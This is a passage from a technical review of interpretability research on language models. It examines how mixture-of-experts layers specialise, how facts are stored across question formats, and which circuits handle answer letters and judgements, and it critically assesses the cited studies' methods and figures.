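Their measure of concentration, the Gini coefficient, supports the same conclusion. It is 0 when all experts have equal weight and approaches 1 when one expert has all the weight. If $k$ of $N$ experts shared the weight equally and the rest had none, it would be $1 - k/N$.

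| Model | Experts per token | $1 - k/N$ | Reported Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The weight averaged over all the questions was therefore about as concentrated as a single token's weight could be. If the last token had varied freely, the average should have been spread over more experts. But the inputs can't have been identical, because the overlap between domains fell to 0.53 in one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

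The researchers repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages, which presumably end in more varied tokens. They again found small committees, with 12% to 66% of the weight in the 14 layers they report, and concluded that the format of MMLU was not responsible. But only 8 of the 28 committee members for web text were also on the same layer's committee for exam questions. Expert 60 was the only member of layer 10's committee both times, so it may well be a generalist. Membership for most of the others seems to depend on the kind of text or its last token.

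Wang and colleagues also removed the committee from one layer at a time by suppressing its router weights. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 39% to between 3% and 19%, and the share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to at least 33%. They acknowledge that they did not compare this with removing other experts of similar weight.

After the removal at the deepest layer tested, the model answered 62% of the questions but got only 3% of all questions right. About one answer in twenty was therefore correct, whereas guessing would give one in four. A loss of knowledge would lower accuracy to the level of guessing, not far below it, so the removal probably disrupted the way the model gives its answers.

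### Experts for narrow operations

An expert that the router picks may still add very little to the residual stream, so Herbst and colleagues ranked passages by the size of each expert's contribution, $g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x) \rVert$, the router weight times the length of the expert's output. For each expert, they gave a language model the top 20 passages and the tokens that the expert promoted most, and asked for a one-sentence description.

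The descriptions Herbst and colleagues obtained for the experts are mostly narrower than a school subject. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Another continues chemical names after endings like "-amine". An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative geography of Iran, from province to county to district. A few experts are closer to subject specialists, such as one in OLMoE for patents and legal citations. The researchers conclude that experts specialise in fine-grained tasks, not in broad domains or individual tokens.

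To test the descriptions, they had a second language model use each one to sort ten passages on which the expert was highly active from ten on which other experts were. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8. F1 combines precision (the share of selected passages that are correct) and recall (the share of correct passages that are selected):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

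Lasy and colleagues point out that selecting every passage would already score 0.67 in this test, because half the passages are correct. The correct passages also came from the expert's strongest activations, which descriptions tend to fit best.

Herbst and colleagues then wrote new sentences based on the descriptions of 30 experts in OLMoE. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should become active on the second "the" and promote "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the expert was inactive in 80% of cases.

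This is good evidence that the descriptions predict routing, but weaker evidence about the experts' effects. Only eight experts run per token in OLMoE, so nearly any expert that runs will be among the top eight contributors. The average expert is also inactive on 87.5% of tokens, so the 80% is no better than expected without any specialisation. The researchers didn't remove the experts to see whether the model still predicted "room".

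For their last argument, they grouped the tokens that a model can output into 10, 50, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 clusters of similar tokens, and measured how far the tokens promoted by each expert differed from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was by far the largest with 5,000 clusters, which they take as evidence that experts have narrow tasks. But if each fine cluster lies inside a coarse one, using finer clusters can't reduce the difference, even for an expert that covers the whole of biology. An increase alone is therefore not evidence of narrow specialities, though its large size is some evidence.

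### Splitting each latent among the experts

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured what each expert contributes to individual features. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models that Wang and colleagues studied. Each autoencoder has about a million latents. A layer's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of its experts, so the activation of an active latent $i$ splits exactly into one term per expert:

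$$z_i = b_i + \sum_{j \in S} g_j \,(w_i \cdot u_j)$$

Here $S$ is the set of experts that run, $g_j$ is the router weight of expert $j$, $u_j$ is its output, and $w_i$ and $b_i$ belong to the latent. If the terms for three experts are 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. The researchers counted negative terms as zero and averaged the shares over 1.5 billion tokens of text.

Experts' contributions to a latent were much more unequal than their router weights. At layer 30, the expert with the highest weight for a token received 23% of the weight on average, but the largest contributor to a latent supplied 51% of the total.

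The researchers count an expert as dominant for a latent if its average share of the latent's activation is at least 20%. Exactly one expert was dominant for 57% of the latents in layer 4, 62% in layer 30 and 57% in layer 46. Only 4% to 14% had none. The 20% threshold is low, since up to five experts could meet it, and a latent with one dominant expert may still get most of its activation from the others combined.

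Different experts dominate almost entirely separate sets of latents. Around 40% of pairs of experts share no latents, and the median overlap is about 0.0001. This adds little to the previous result, because the sets must be nearly separate if most latents have only one dominant expert. By contrast, *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* reports that in six models the spaces of directions that experts use overlap substantially. Both findings can be true, because two experts can write to different latents with similar directions.

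The content of the latents is more informative. Zhuo and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.5 to describe up to 2,000 latents from each expert's set at layer 30, label each expert from the most frequent words in the descriptions, and sort the 128 labels into groups, which produced eleven domains.

| Domain | Experts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 28 | Java and Android programming |
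| Text form | 21 | Punctuation and text formatting |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 20 | Coordinate and Euclidean geometry |
| Applied science | 18 | Chemistry terminology and notation |
| Language | 8 | Idioms and figurative comparisons |
| Culture and recreation | 7 | Animals and classical arts |
| Entities and identifiers | 7 | Biographical life events and relationships |
| Safety and advice | 5 | Food recipes and ingredient descriptions |
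| Commerce | 5 | Monetary amounts and pricing calculations |
| Society and law | 5 | Legal documents and proceedings |
| Time and place | 4 | Physical geography and weather |

The total of eleven groups means little, because the instructions asked for 6 to 13 and ideally about ten. Several experts have labels that concern biology or medicine, and two have labels that mention legal documents, so neither field is confined to a single expert. The groups for text form, language, and entities and identifiers together contain 36 experts. A count based on school subjects would have missed these groups.

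The domain labels also fit a separate measurement, the number of latents that two experts have in common. Of the 20 pairs of experts with the most latents in common, 19 belong to the same domain, compared with 13% of all pairs. This makes it unlikely that the labels are arbitrary.

For four experts, the researchers checked how many of the latents fit the expert's main theme. For the Java expert, 87% did, compared with 1.9% of latents sampled from the other 127 experts. But those experts have many more latents in total. If the same number of latents were sampled from each expert, the other experts together would have $127 \times 0.019 \approx 2.4$ Java latents for every 0.87 in the Java expert's sample, nearly three times as many. The Java expert may mainly process Java, but much of the model's processing of Java seems to happen in other experts. Removing the Java expert might therefore do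 only limited harm to the model's performance on Java code.

The autoencoder also misses 25% of the variation in the output of layer 30, the only layer whose experts the researchers labelled. In layer 46 it misses less than 8%.

### How one model can look both shared and divided

Wang and colleagues found nearly the same experts for every domain in Qwen3-30B-A3B, while Zhuo and colleagues found largely separate ones. Both results can be correct. As an invented example, suppose a layer runs three experts, A, B and C, on a biology question and on a law question.

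| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router weight, biology question | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Router weight, law question | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Alignment with an "enzymes" latent | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Alignment with a "contracts" latent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The alignment $w_i \cdot u_j$ measures how strongly an expert's output activates the latent when the latent is in use. The same three experts have the highest weights for both subjects, so the overlap is 1, and A appears to be the main expert in a group used for both.

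On the biology question, the contributions to the "enzymes" latent are the weights times the alignments:

$$0.40 \times 0.1 = 0.04, \qquad 0.35 \times 2.0 = 0.70, \qquad 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.025$$

B supplies $0.70/0.765$, or about 92%, and A only 5%. Similarly, C supplies 92% of the "contracts" latent on the law question. The main contributor changes from B to C between the two questions, although the router weights hardly change. A may be doing something that both questions need, such as preparing to give an answer.

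Differences in averaging increase the contrast. The contribution index counts every question equally, so an expert needs a high weight on many questions to rank highly. Zhuo and colleagues counted every latent equally and averaged its shares only over the tokens on which it was active. An expert that dominates thousands of rare latents can therefore have a large set but a low average router weight.

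The two studies also used different tokens. One used the last token of each exam question, and the other used every token of ordinary text. Computing both measures on the same exam question tokens would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures and how much from the text.

### Several unrelated specialities

Zhuo and colleagues labelled one expert at layer 30 "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness". It dominates both latents about exercise and health and latents about algorithms. One of the algorithm latents responds to "<=" only in the loop of a binary search. A list of the tokens sent to this expert would mostly contain words like "the" and "and", so it would hardly show that the expert handles algorithms. Other labels in the same layer include "Python competitive programming and Star Wars" and "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics".

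Lasy and colleagues argue that such combinations are normal. Their superposed specialisation hypothesis is that an expert handles narrow features that are largely unrelated. On the rival hypothesis, which they call domain specialisation, an expert's features are similar and together make up a coherent field such as medicine. Under either hypothesis, each expert has to handle several narrow topics, because text contains many more of them than a layer has experts.

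The theory of superposition gives a reason to expect a single expert to handle unrelated topics. Features that rarely occur together can share neurons with little interference, so putting Java and cooking in one expert may cause less interference than putting Java and JavaScript together. But related topics may also need similar computations, which would favour putting them in the same expert.

The other reason is load balancing, a penalty during training for using some experts much more than others. If a training batch contains mostly medical text, the penalty pushes the router to spread medical tokens over all the experts. It has this effect only if a batch covers few topics, and OLMoE's batches of 4 million tokens probably cover many. The argument is therefore weak for OLMoE unless its training applies the penalty to smaller portions of text.

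To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 sparse autoencoder latents that best predicted whether the router would pick a given expert. They sorted descriptions of the latents into about 50 clusters by meaning and counted how many clusters each expert's latents fell into. Domain specialisation, as they define it, predicts one cluster, and superposed specialisation predicts close to 20. The average was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Latents assigned to clusters at random would fall into

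$$50 \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

clusters. So the experts are far from having one theme, but their latents are clearly more related than a random selection.

Predicting that an expert will specialise in a single cluster is also too strict. With 50 clusters, anatomy, diseases and medical procedures might each have their own, and an expert for all of medicine would count as having three specialities. Repeating the count with broader clusters would show whether the 11 narrow themes belong to a few fields or to many.

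In a second test, Lasy and colleagues had one language model describe each expert from 45 latents, and another use the description to judge whether passages contained tokens sent to that expert. They chose ordinary passages, 15% of which contained such tokens, so that selecting every passage would score only 0.26.

| Basis of the description | gpt-oss-20b (F1) | OLMoE (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 latents | 0.49 | 0.60 |
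| Passages where the expert adds most (the method of Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Tokens most often sent to the expert, matched without a language model | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Descriptions with several themes predict routing better than the others, as superposed specialisation would suggest, but they are far from complete. In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, average precision was 0.47 and average recall 0.64, so more than half of the selected passages were wrong and about a third of the correct ones were missing. The method of Herbst and colleagues scored low, which also suggests that their descriptions fit the strongest activations much better than typical ones.

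Experts can matter for one language or task even when specialisation is superposed. Lasy and colleagues cite work in which researchers removed half of a model's experts and the model kept most of its ability to write code. This shows that the remaining experts were enough for code, but it doesn't show that they only handle code. Similarly, an expert that often processes Spanish may mostly process other text.

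It is less clear whether the results of Zhuo and colleagues support the hypothesis. Most of their labels name one theme or several related ones, but they instructed the labelling model to use at most nine words per label and drop minor themes. They also studied what experts write, whereas Lasy and colleagues studied the inputs that lead the router to pick an expert. An expert could receive many kinds of input and apply a similar operation to all of them.

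Single experts may also be the wrong unit to study. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* divides the vector that enters each layer into a part that determines the router's choice and a part that doesn't affect it. In six models, the language, the token and its position were mainly in the part that doesn't affect routing, while the other part represented something more abstract that changed from layer to layer. As the title suggests, a token's path through a sequence of experts may have a clearer meaning than any single expert. These results are hard to reconcile with the OpenMoE finding that routing depends mostly on the token.

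### Removing experts from models that answer factual questions

Dixit and colleagues used Shapley values to measure how much each of Mixtral's 256 experts matters for naming capital cities. They put the experts in a random order, added them to the model one by one, and recorded how much each addition improved the score. The Shapley value of expert $j$ is its average improvement over many such orders:

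$$\phi_j = \text{average of } \left[ V(S \cup \{j\}) - V(S) \right]$$

where $S$ contains the experts that come before $j$ in the order, and $V$ is the model's score with only those experts. The researchers sampled 1,000 orders, which took almost nine days on one graphics processor. Besides capitals, the tasks were addition, subtraction, multiplication and identifying the language of a sentence in each of five languages.

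In the first six layers, the experts that mattered for one task tended to matter for all of them. In later layers, the experts' contributions remained similar across kinds of arithmetic and across languages, but not across the three domains. The first and last layers mattered most for capitals, and the middle layers mattered most for arithmetic. One expert in an early layer was important for every task. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16%, while removing the other seven in its layer made little difference.

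This is better evidence for specialised experts than routing counts, because it measures effects on the answers. But only one task tests factual knowledge, and it covers 20 or 30 countries (the paper gives both numbers). The later experts could be specific to facts, to geography or to answers that are names. The answers to the arithmetic tasks are all numbers, so the similarity between these tasks could also reflect the form of the answer.

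In a model this large, Shapley values may also not reflect how much an expert matters in normal use, because many of the comparisons they average may involve a model that can't answer anything. When experts are added in random order, half of the others are missing on average when a given expert joins. In a separate test, removing the 40 experts that contributed most to arithmetic reduced Mixtral's accuracy on school mathematics problems to zero.

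Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, compared several factual relations. They scored neurons as Yu and Ananiadou had, by how much each one raised the log probability of the correct answer. For each relation, they took the 100 highest-scoring neurons and ranked the experts by how many of those neurons each contained.

The top five experts for capitals, official languages and birthplaces overlapped. All three relations shared expert 59 in layer 20 of Qwen 1.5-MoE and expert 56 in layer 13 of OLMoE. The top experts for the colour of a fruit and the category of an object also overlapped with each other, but these two relations shared no top-five expert with the other three in either model. This suggests that experts are grouped by type of entity or answer, like some of the relation neurons that Liu and colleagues found, though the evidence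 covers only five relations.

Li and colleagues then blocked the top ten experts for each relation and measured the mean reciprocal rank. A correct answer counts as 1 if the model ranks it first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

| Relation | Qwen 1.5-MoE, intact | Ten blocked | OLMoE, intact | Ten blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Capital | 0.71 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
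| Official language | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Category of an object | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The abstract reports a 76% drop for OLMoE, but this is apparently a misreading of the fall to 0.76, which is a 24% drop. Most of the other effects in Qwen 1.5-MoE are small, and blocking only the top expert for capitals lowered the model's score on them from 0.71 to 0.68. The researchers attribute this resilience to the model's greater depth and its shared experts. The shared experts are important in this model. Without any routed experts, the correct answer was in the top ten for only 3% of questions, but with the shared experts and one routed expert per token, this rose to 82%, close to the normal 85%.

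In another test on Qwen 1.5-MoE, Li and colleagues suppressed an attention head in layer 19, and performance fell by 29%. Forcing expert 59 in layer 20 to run restored performance to 85% of its original level, recovering about half of the loss. This is direct evidence that the expert can help with recall. The evidence would be stronger if they had also forced a different expert to run and found no recovery.

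These figures do not show that the experts are specific to a relation, because the researchers do not compare the blocked experts with others that run equally often, or test the experts for one relation on questions about another. A simple first test would be to block the capital experts and ask about fruit and official languages. If performance fell on official languages but not on fruit, the experts would matter for places rather than for capitals alone.

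## Do the groupings reflect what is asked or how it is asked?

Many of the groupings described so far could partly reflect the format of the questions. For example, the three legal benchmarks were all multiple-choice, and most of the physical reasoning tasks shared a template. One way to separate format from content is to ask for the same fact in several formats. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) did this in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* and concluded that models store facts separately for different formats. Their experiments show that format matters a great deal but don't establish how the facts are stored.

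### One fact, six formats

The researchers used 230 facts from five relations: capitals, official languages, the countries of landmarks, the cities of company headquarters and the instruments people play. They wrote ten wordings for each of six formats.

| Format | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The capital city of France is | Paris |
| Fill in the blank | The capital city of France is ___. | Paris |
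| Open question | What is the capital city of France? | Paris |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four numbered cities | The number beside Paris |
| Negative multiple choice | Which of two cities is not the capital of France? | The number beside the other city |
| Verification | True or false: the capital city of France is Paris | True |

If a model looks up every fact in one shared store, a fact it can give in one format should be available in any other format it has learned. Elhelo and colleagues tested this on 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. They counted a fact as known in a format once the average probability of the right answer passed 0.6, on a scale where guessing is 0. They counted a format as learned once the model knew a quarter of the facts in it. If $E(f,t)$ is the first checkpoint at which the model knows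 fact $f$ in format $t$, and $E(t)$ is the first at which it has learned the format, a shared store predicts

$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\text{any other format}),\ E(t)\big)$$

The model learned multiple choice at about 99,000 training steps. If it could already fill in "Paris" at 80,000 steps, it should have been able to pick Paris from a list by 99,000. This prediction failed in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test it. The failure rate was 50.3% in a 32-billion-parameter model, though it fell to 33.5% with a stricter threshold of 0.8.

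These percentages probably overstate the separation. When a format first counts as learned, the model may still fail on three quarters of the facts in it. If the model already knows some of those facts in another format, the failures count as evidence against a shared store, even if it gets the facts right at the next checkpoint. Completion had the most failures (68%), but "The capital city of France is" has many sensible continuations besides "Paris", such as "a" or "located", so a model can know the fact without giving "Paris" a probability above 0.6. With the threshold at 0.8, the 7B model never counted as having learned completion.

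The researchers also modelled the log probability of the right answer as a sum:

$$\log P = m + a_{\text{fact}} + b_{\text{format}} + c_{\text{fact, format}} + \text{error}$$

Here $m$ is the overall average, $a$ depends on the fact, $b$ on the format and $c$ on the combination of the two. The error term covers differences between wordings. They argue that a shared store would make $c$ zero. In the final model, $c$ explained 23% of the variance, compared with 35% for the fact, 3% for the format and 39% for the wording. So some facts are easier in one format and others in another, but a shared store could produce this too. For instance, multiple choice is easier when the wrong options are implausible, which has nothing to do with where the model stores the fact.

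### A separate set for each format

For the second experiment, Elhelo and colleagues searched inside four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters for neurons and heads that matter for one fact in one format. They dropped completion and, for some relations, added questions that need two facts. The search learns a mask, a list that marks each neuron and head as selected or not, by minimising the sum of four penalties:

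$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{necessity}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sufficiency}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{specificity}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}}$$

The *necessity* penalty is high if the model still answers correctly with the selected components set to zero. It is the squared difference between the probability of the right answer after this ablation and the chance level, which is 0 for an open question and 0.25 for one with four options. If the probability of "Paris" for the open question about the capital of France is 0.2 after ablation, the penalty is $(0.2 - 0)^2 = 0.04$.

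For the *sufficiency* penalty, the researchers replace "France" with meaningless letters, so the model can't tell which country the question is about. They then set the selected components' activations to their values on the original question. The penalty is high if this doesn't restore the answer "Paris".

The *specificity* penalty is high if the ablation changes the answer to "True or false: the capital city of France is Paris" or to "What is the capital city of Japan?" It is also high if the mask's activations restore answers to questions in other formats or about other countries. The *sparsity* penalty keeps the selection small.

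The researchers trained each mask on five wordings and tested it on two others. They searched for each fact's masks one at a time and did not let a mask reuse components from an earlier one. They used only facts that the model answered reliably in every format.

In a representative result, for official languages in OLMo-2-7B, ablating the set for a fact and format lowered accuracy on that combination by 29% to 89%, depending on the format, but changed accuracy by at most 8% for the same fact in other formats and for other facts in the same format. Restoring the selected activations recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost by hiding the subject. In Gemma 2 27B, ablation lowered accuracy on the target combination by 10% to 93% and changed accuracy on the rest by at most 2%. The smallest drops were usually in negative multiple choice, where guessing still gets half the questions right.

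### Could a shared store give the same result?

A model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a search may find a set that matters for only one question format even if both formats use the same neurons to retrieve the fact. In a hypothetical example, neuron A stores the fact and is used in both formats, while neurons B, C and D have small side effects that differ between formats.

| Neuron | Adds to the right answer, open question | Adds to the right answer, multiple choice |
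|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 |
| B | 2 | −1 |
| C | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 |

In the open question, removing B, C and D lowers the score of "Paris" from 11 to 6, so the model gets the question wrong if the next-best city scores 7. In multiple choice, the same removal changes nothing, because the effects of B and C cancel out. The set {B, C, D} is therefore necessary for the open question and specific to it, although the fact is in A.

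The sufficiency test makes such accidents less likely because the selected components must also carry enough information to restore "Paris". But a component can carry the answer without storing it. If A retrieves "Paris" and passes it to neurons that are active only in open questions, those neurons' activations already contain the answer when the researchers copy them.

Elhelo and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that ablating a shared store should harm a fact in every format, and that ablating the parts that read from the store in one format should harm every fact in that format. They observed neither result. They add that a part that reads out one fact in one format already encodes which fact to read out, so the distinction between storing and reading hardly matters. This argument works if the search removes the whole store or the whole reading mechanism. But the specificity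 penalty steers the search away from both, and towards whichever pieces of a widely shared mechanism affect France more than Japan.

The researchers' controls rule out some simpler explanations. The masks don't depend on the exact sentences used to find them, since they also worked on held-out wordings. The separation is also not an artefact of barring the masks from sharing components. When the researchers retrained the masks without that constraint, the sets for different formats still had an average overlap of only 0.05 for neurons and 0.006 for heads. Random sets of neurons from the same layers had an overlap of 0.004.

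These controls don't show how much two searches for the same fact in the same format would overlap. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) ran a comparable check on GPT-2 small in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, whose method Elhelo and colleagues adapted. They looked for individual weights whose removal suppressed a small group of facts, such as facts about types of location, and ran each search with three random seeds. The three sets of weights for the same group of facts overlapped by about 3.7%, and sets for different groups by about 3.6%, so overlap barely distinguished repeated searches for the same facts from searches for different ones. Removing all three sets for a group raised perplexity on its facts by 1,984, compared with 379 for a single set, so no single search had found all the weights that mattered.

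The comparison isn't exact, because Elhelo and colleagues masked neurons and heads, not weights. When Bayazit and colleagues masked whole neurons, the sets from different seeds overlapped by 34% to 44%. If the newer method is equally stable across seeds, an overlap of 5% between formats would be good evidence of separation. But the neuron masks in GPT-2 small were much less selective, and on one of the two collections of facts they harmed unrelated facts more than random neurons did.

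It would help to repeat the search for the same fact and format with a new seed, and to run it on prompts that differ trivially, such as those ending in "Answer:" and those ending in "Reply:". If the search also finds separate sets for these, it would find them for almost any difference between prompts. Elhelo and colleagues suggest a related test, in which the first set is excluded and the search looks for another that has the same function.

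For now, the result shows that disrupting a fact in one format can leave it nearly intact in others. This fits query localisation, the idea that each way of asking has its own neurons. It also means an edit tested in one format may fail in another. The result is weaker evidence that the model holds several copies of the fact.

### Which formats share components

Elhelo and colleagues also measured how entangled each format is with the others. Their score for a fact and format is the average of three numbers: the share of the target's performance that remains after ablation, the average change for other facts in the same format, and the average change for the same fact in other formats. The score is 0 when ablation eliminates the target's performance and changes nothing else.

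The mean was 0.21 for formats in which the model chooses or checks an answer, and 0.11 for formats in which it produces one. Ordinary multiple choice (0.15) was close to open questions (0.12) and filling in blanks (0.13), while verification (0.25) and negative multiple choice (0.24) were higher.

However, a high score can result from the search failing to find an effective set, rather than from formats sharing components. Even with no side effects, a set that removes only 40% of its target's performance scores $0.6/3 = 0.2$. The researchers do link these two explanations, since the specificity penalty stops a mask from removing components that other formats need.

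The training checkpoints show a clearer asymmetry. Once the 7B model knew a fact in a format that requires producing the answer, it also knew that fact in other formats when expected, in 40% to 94% of cases. Once it knew a fact in ordinary or negative multiple choice, the figure was only 3% to 42% for formats other than verification. Picking an answer such as Paris from a list takes less knowledge than producing it, because the model can sometimes eliminate the other cities.

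Studies of other tasks also find that changing the format can change which components matter. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares 136 pairs of variants of the same task and reports that a circuit found on one variant often fails on the other. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) examines 13 models that solve the same arithmetic in digits and in words. The top 1% of components for digits had an overlap of 0.145 with those for English words and about 0.07 with those for Spanish or Italian words, compared with 0.005 expected by chance.

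In that arithmetic study, models whose circuits for digits and English overlapped more were also more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75). This may be because a model does well in a new format when it can reuse components it already has. But low overlap could also be a result of failure rather than its cause, since a model that can't do a task has no working circuit to find, and median accuracy was 87% in digits but 7% in Italian.

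Tasks with similar prompts do not always have similar circuits, either. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) includes a spelling task with input similar to an arithmetic task's, and reports that the two tasks' circuits were not notably alike. Surface form therefore can't explain every grouping, at least for tasks as different as spelling and arithmetic.

### Reasoning before answering

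If each format has its own components, a model might still be able to answer after one set is damaged by restating the question in another format. It could do this through chain-of-thought reasoning, in which it writes out its steps before answering. For a multiple-choice question, it could write "The capital of France is Paris" and then use that sentence to choose an option.

Elhelo and colleagues reused their masks to compare direct answers with answers given after reasoning. For landmarks and their countries in Gemma-2-9B, ablating the set of components for the format in use lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly and by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. For each fact, they then ablated the most harmful of the other formats' sets. This lowered accuracy by at most 8% when the model answered directly and by 11% to 31% when it reasoned first. They conclude that reasoning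 draws on the components of several formats.

The first result is convincing evidence that reasoning can recover a fact that the model has lost in direct answering. The second could also mean that ablating the sets disturbs the model's writing in general, since with reasoning, the set for the format in use did about as much harm as the worst of the others. The search trained the masks to preserve performance on other formats during direct answers, so the low damage there is partly a result of that training. It did not train them to be harmless while the model writes up to 200 tokens of reasoning, where an error in any token can spoil the answer. Ablating random sets of the same size during reasoning would help distinguish these explanations.

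### The answer letter

In a multiple-choice exam, the model has to work out which option is right and then find its letter, a step unrelated to the subject. In the pilot by Armstrong and colleagues, the last-token states grouped by this letter, so anyone who had sorted them by subject area would mostly have been studying the answer letters.

The final recordings left out the answer options, but the ablation tests still scored the answer letters. If ablating a set of neurons disrupts the choice of a letter, accuracy falls in all four groups of subjects. This could have hidden some of the difference between subjects in the damage matrices. Choosing a letter may also have added to the overlap between experts that Wang and colleagues found at the last token.

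An early study, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), identified some of the components responsible in Chinchilla, an older 70-billion-parameter model. On six MMLU subjects, 32 attention heads and 13 MLP blocks supplied 80% of the direct contributions in favour of the correct letter. Replacing the outputs of all 45 with those from a question with a different correct letter usually made the model give that letter.

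The "correct letter" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and raise its score. They depend on earlier heads that collect information from the text of that option. Other heads always attend to the same letter, and most of the 13 MLP blocks mainly promote one or two letters. None of these components is specific to sociology or medicine, so ablating them would lower accuracy in every subject.

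The correct letter heads seem to use both the position in the list and the particular letters, so they don't have a simple description either. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the heads pick out "the Nth item in a list". They built a simplified version of the heads' attention from ordinary questions and tested it on questions with random capitals in place of A to D. It achieved only a third to a half of the improvement in loss that a perfect result would have given.

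A model can also contain the information needed to answer a question but fail to give the answer's letter. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, but 32% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% with letters and 65% with answer texts. Dropping the questions that a weak model gets wrong may therefore select for skill at giving letters as well as for knowledge.

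Newer work examines when models choose an answer and when they link it to a letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) traces the choice of answer to one to three middle layers at the last token, after which a few heads promote the answer's letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found signs that Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B choose earlier in the prompt. They trained classifiers to read the model's choice from its internal states, then reassigned the letters without changing the order of the options. Just after the last option, the classifiers could still identify the chosen option's position in the list but not its new letter. Near the end of the prompt, they could identify the letter but no longer the position.

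What the recorded states reveal depends on where in the prompt they are taken. States at the last token mostly reveal the letter of the chosen answer. States at the end of the options reveal its position among the options, which is closer to the content but still not a subject area. Attribution patching has a similar problem, because its results depend on how the paired prompts differ. It will pick out components that handle letters or positions if only the order of the options changes, but it can pick out components that use the question if the question changes. *Query Circuits* (2025) warns that the form of the altered question affects whether a circuit for MMLU shows factual retrieval or the matching of answers to their labels.

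### Judging answers and recalling them

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model must judge each option as well as recall facts. The components used for judging may differ from those used for recall and may be shared across many subjects. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied five models on five kinds of judgement, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two sentences mean the same thing.

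The models judged every item twice, once on a scale of 1 to 5 and once with a label such as yes or no. The two judgements could conflict. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers found a circuit for each format and called the part the circuits shared the "latent evaluator". Of the 17 heads they analysed for grammaticality in Gemma-3-12B, 3 were used for both formats, 9 only for ratings and 5 only for labels.

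They then zeroed the common heads and MLP blocks and tested the models on factual questions. These are the results for MMLU questions on clinical knowledge, as percentages:

| Model | Intact | Latent evaluator zeroed | Random parts zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78 | 48 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | 47 | 22 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79 | 18 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88 | 85 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79 | 82 | 80 |

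Feldhus and colleagues conclude that judging is separate from knowledge in every model except Gemma-3-12B. The random control makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is. They drew the random parts from the whole network, while the latent evaluator is mainly in the middle and late layers. Removing an early MLP block can disrupt everything after it. In Qwen2.5-14B, the random results had a standard deviation of 31 points, so the damage depended heavily on which parts they drew. Random parts from the same layers would be a fairer comparison. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B also lost about 30 points, which is hard to describe as sparing knowledge.

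The exception is the most useful result for interpreting exam scores. In Gemma-3-12B, zeroing the three common heads lowered scores by 14 to 18 points on each of the three MMLU subjects tested (clinical knowledge, abstract algebra and physics), while zeroing three random heads had no effect on clinical knowledge. Zeroing the common heads made no difference when the model only had to complete a factual sentence. They seem to help the model compare options rather than recall medical facts. Someone who tested only on MMLU could easily have mistaken them for general knowledge heads.

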